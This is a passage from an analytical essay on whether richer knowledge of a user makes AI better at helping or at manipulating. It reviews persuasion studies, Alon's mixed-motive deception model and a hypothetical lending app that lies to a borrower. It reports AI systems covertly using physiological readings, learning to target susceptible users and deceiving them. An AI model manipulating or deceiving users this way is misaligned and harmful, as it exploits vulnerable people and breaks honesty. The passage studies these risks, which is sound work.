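Recent studies disagree on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, research on generative AI commonly finds that individualized messages do better than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 has beaten human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But when Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing a model's arguments, each had an effect of less than one percentage point, The Decoder reports, while every extra factual statement added about 0.3 points. A study of political persuasion covered in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) also found that any advantage of tailoring was extremely small. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*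 (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports mixed results from two experiments in which a total of 1,300 people read charity appeals and could donate a ten-cent bonus. The appeals were generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a different kind of person. Tailoring to the reader helped in the second experiment, while in the first the appeals tailored to a different kind of person did worse.

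Most of this research concerns profiles, or facts about a person that change little from day to day. The lender's advantage over Ruth comes from knowing her state on a particular evening. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing that kind of knowledge. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued about four everyday opinions with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot, which always took the opposite side. In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received readings of the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the readings.

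Before participants knew about the sensors, they rated the chatbot that had the sensor readings 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the one that didn't. Over the whole study, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them.

This might show that access to someone's momentary state makes a persuader roughly twice as likely to persuade them, but the study is small, and the chatbot without readings also lacked the instruction to infer the person's state. In a preliminary test, judges comparing written replies saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both the readings and an instruction to use them, 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the readings alone. So the readings did change how the chatbot wrote, but not necessarily by telling it anything true about the person.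 The chatbot with readings also asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the other. People may find an opponent who makes statements more convincing than one who keeps asking questions, and a chatbot could write that way without any readings.

Small average effects are also only partly reassuring, because they can hide larger effects on a few people. If personalization moved one person in ten by eight points and had no effect on the rest, the average would be 0.8 points, within the range that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A political campaign could reasonably ignore an effect of that size, but a lender would be content to influence one person in ten, particularly if it could tell who they were. In the training experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out susceptible users who made up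 only 2% of the total.

Long deceptions probably require the most knowledge about a person. The app can tell Ruth that her landlord allows no grace period, and the lie only has to last until she takes the advance that evening. To keep her believing it for a year, the app would have to track what she believes, foresee that she might ring the landlord or talk to a neighbor, and have an explanation ready that she would accept. None of the experiments described here ran for longer than a short conversation, so they can't show how much a deep user model adds to a long deception.

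### Theory of mind and deceit in people

If people who are better at inferring what others are thinking also lied or manipulated more, that would be a reason to expect the same of AI systems. Psychologists have studied this question in children. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) suggests that people might use theory of mind to deceive or exploit others better, citing a 2021 meta-analysis by Lee and Imuta on lying and theory of mind.

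The computational neuroscientist Nitay Alon makes a stronger claim in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, writing that children learn to deceive other children once they have had training in theory of mind. The title of the 2018 study Alon cites for this, *Learning to deceive has cognitive benefits*, suggests the reverse, that practice in deceiving improves other mental skills. Both could be true, in which case theory of mind and deception would develop together, much as the second sense of inseparability (shared skill) implies.

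A link between theory of mind and lying would still give the inseparability argument only modest support, and neither Nguyen nor Alon says how strong the link is. A small child who denies taking a biscuit has to grasp that her mother doesn't know what she knows, so lying probably requires some theory of mind, but nearly every adult has that much. This leaves open whether adults who read others unusually well deceive more often, and the skill helps nurses as well as fraudsters. Children's lies are also a poor guide to a program that learns by counting, or to an operator who preselects an option, since neither has to make anybody believe something false.

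Alon's own work models deception mathematically, using a *mixed-motive game*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A seller watches a buyer choose between items and infers which she likes, presumably so it can charge her more for it. A buyer without theory of mind picks the item she likes, while a buyer with it predicts what the seller will infer and feigns interest in the item she likes less. A seller with enough theory of mind to expect this stops trusting her choices.

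Alon measures this skepticism by how far the seller's beliefs move after it sees a choice, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ q(i) · log₂ [q(i) / p(i)],

where p(i) is the probability the seller gave to the buyer preferring item *i* before the choice, and q(i) the probability afterwards. Suppose the seller starts at 50% for each of two items. If one choice moves a trusting seller to 80% and 20%, D is about 0.28 bits. A seller that ignores the choice stays at 50% and D is zero. It has protected itself from the trick at the cost of learning nothing, even from an honest buyer.

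The model supports the inseparability argument on one point, because the buyer's skill consists of predicting how someone will interpret what she does, which on Grice's account is also part of ordinary communication. But the buyer is the manipulator in this example, and she needs a deep model of the seller because the seller is trying to work her out. Ruth takes her app to be on her side, so a lender can influence her with a much shallower model than it would need for someone who expected a trick. The depth a manipulator needs seems to depend on how suspicious the target is.

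Deeper modeling can also cause errors. In later work, Alon found that agents with a high level of theory of mind detect bluffs but also see intentions in random or harmless behavior, which resembles paranoia. A helpful assistant with a very elaborate model of Ruth might make the same mistake and take a short message as a sign of distress when she was only typing on a bus.

Alon's proposed defense doesn't require the agent to model others more deeply than it already does. If its predictions about the other party keep failing, the agent takes this as a sign that it can't model them and switches to a fixed policy, such as refusing to cooperate from then on. The threat of this switch reduced deception by more sophisticated agents. Ruth could protect herself in a similar way without understanding how the app had persuaded her. She could compare the cost the app quoted for each advance with the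 actual cost, and delete the app if the two kept disagreeing.

### Which side gains more from depth

The choice between fund providers and the invented late-evening customers both show that shallow knowledge can be enough for helping and for harming. In the late-evening example, the time of day was about as useful to the helper as to the lender. Jiang and colleagues' customers gave enough information for the manipulation in a single sentence. In cases like these, limiting a system to a shallow user model doesn't separate help from manipulation, although empowerment methods and tests for code show that such a system can still help a lot.

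On current evidence, knowing more about a person seems to improve help more than manipulation, at least over short conversations. Personal profiles added less than a percentage point to persuasion in one large set of experiments, and giving a system with a hidden goal a list of psychological tactics had no clear added effect. By contrast, Kempermann and colleagues found that generic advice was often unsafe for vulnerable clients, and the coding agent tested by Zhou and colleagues did much better with a model of the user. The comparison is rough, because the studies measured different things and the two on help used language models as judges or simulated users.

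There is also a general reason to expect this asymmetry. A manipulator needs to know which message leads to a sale, and the lender's records show that as soon as Ruth accepts. A helper needs to know whether the advance was good for her, which becomes clear a month later, if at all. The evidence is often somewhere the app can't see, such as a conversation with her landlord. Data on behavior alone therefore teach a system a lot about how to sell but very little about whom the sale harms. Unless the user states what she wants, the helper has to learn about her to judge whether a sale would harm her.

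If this is right, a rule that limited every assistant to a shallow user model would hamper counselors and long-term advisers a good deal and a lender rather little. The second objection would then be backwards for counseling and long-term advice. The rule would still make long deceptions harder and remove some levers that a manipulator can't replace by counting, such as Ruth's shame about her debt to her sister.

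Such a rule would also go against current practice. A study described in Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots created 96% of their stored memories about users without the user asking, and that 28% contained data that European law classes as sensitive. Deleting the memories would not be enough either, because language models can infer a writer's age, education and income level even from anonymized text, according to evidence Nguyen cites.

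A direct test of the asymmetry would extend the experiment by Greubel and colleagues. Researchers could give the chatbot either no information about the investor or a long record of her spending and messages, and have it promote the right or the wrong option in each case. The right option would have to depend on the person, for example on whether she will keep paying into a plan after a bad month. If the record increased the share of good choices more than the share of bad ones, then knowing more about a person would aid help more than manipulation. Researchers should also report results separately for people under financial stress, because a small average effect could hide a large effect on them.
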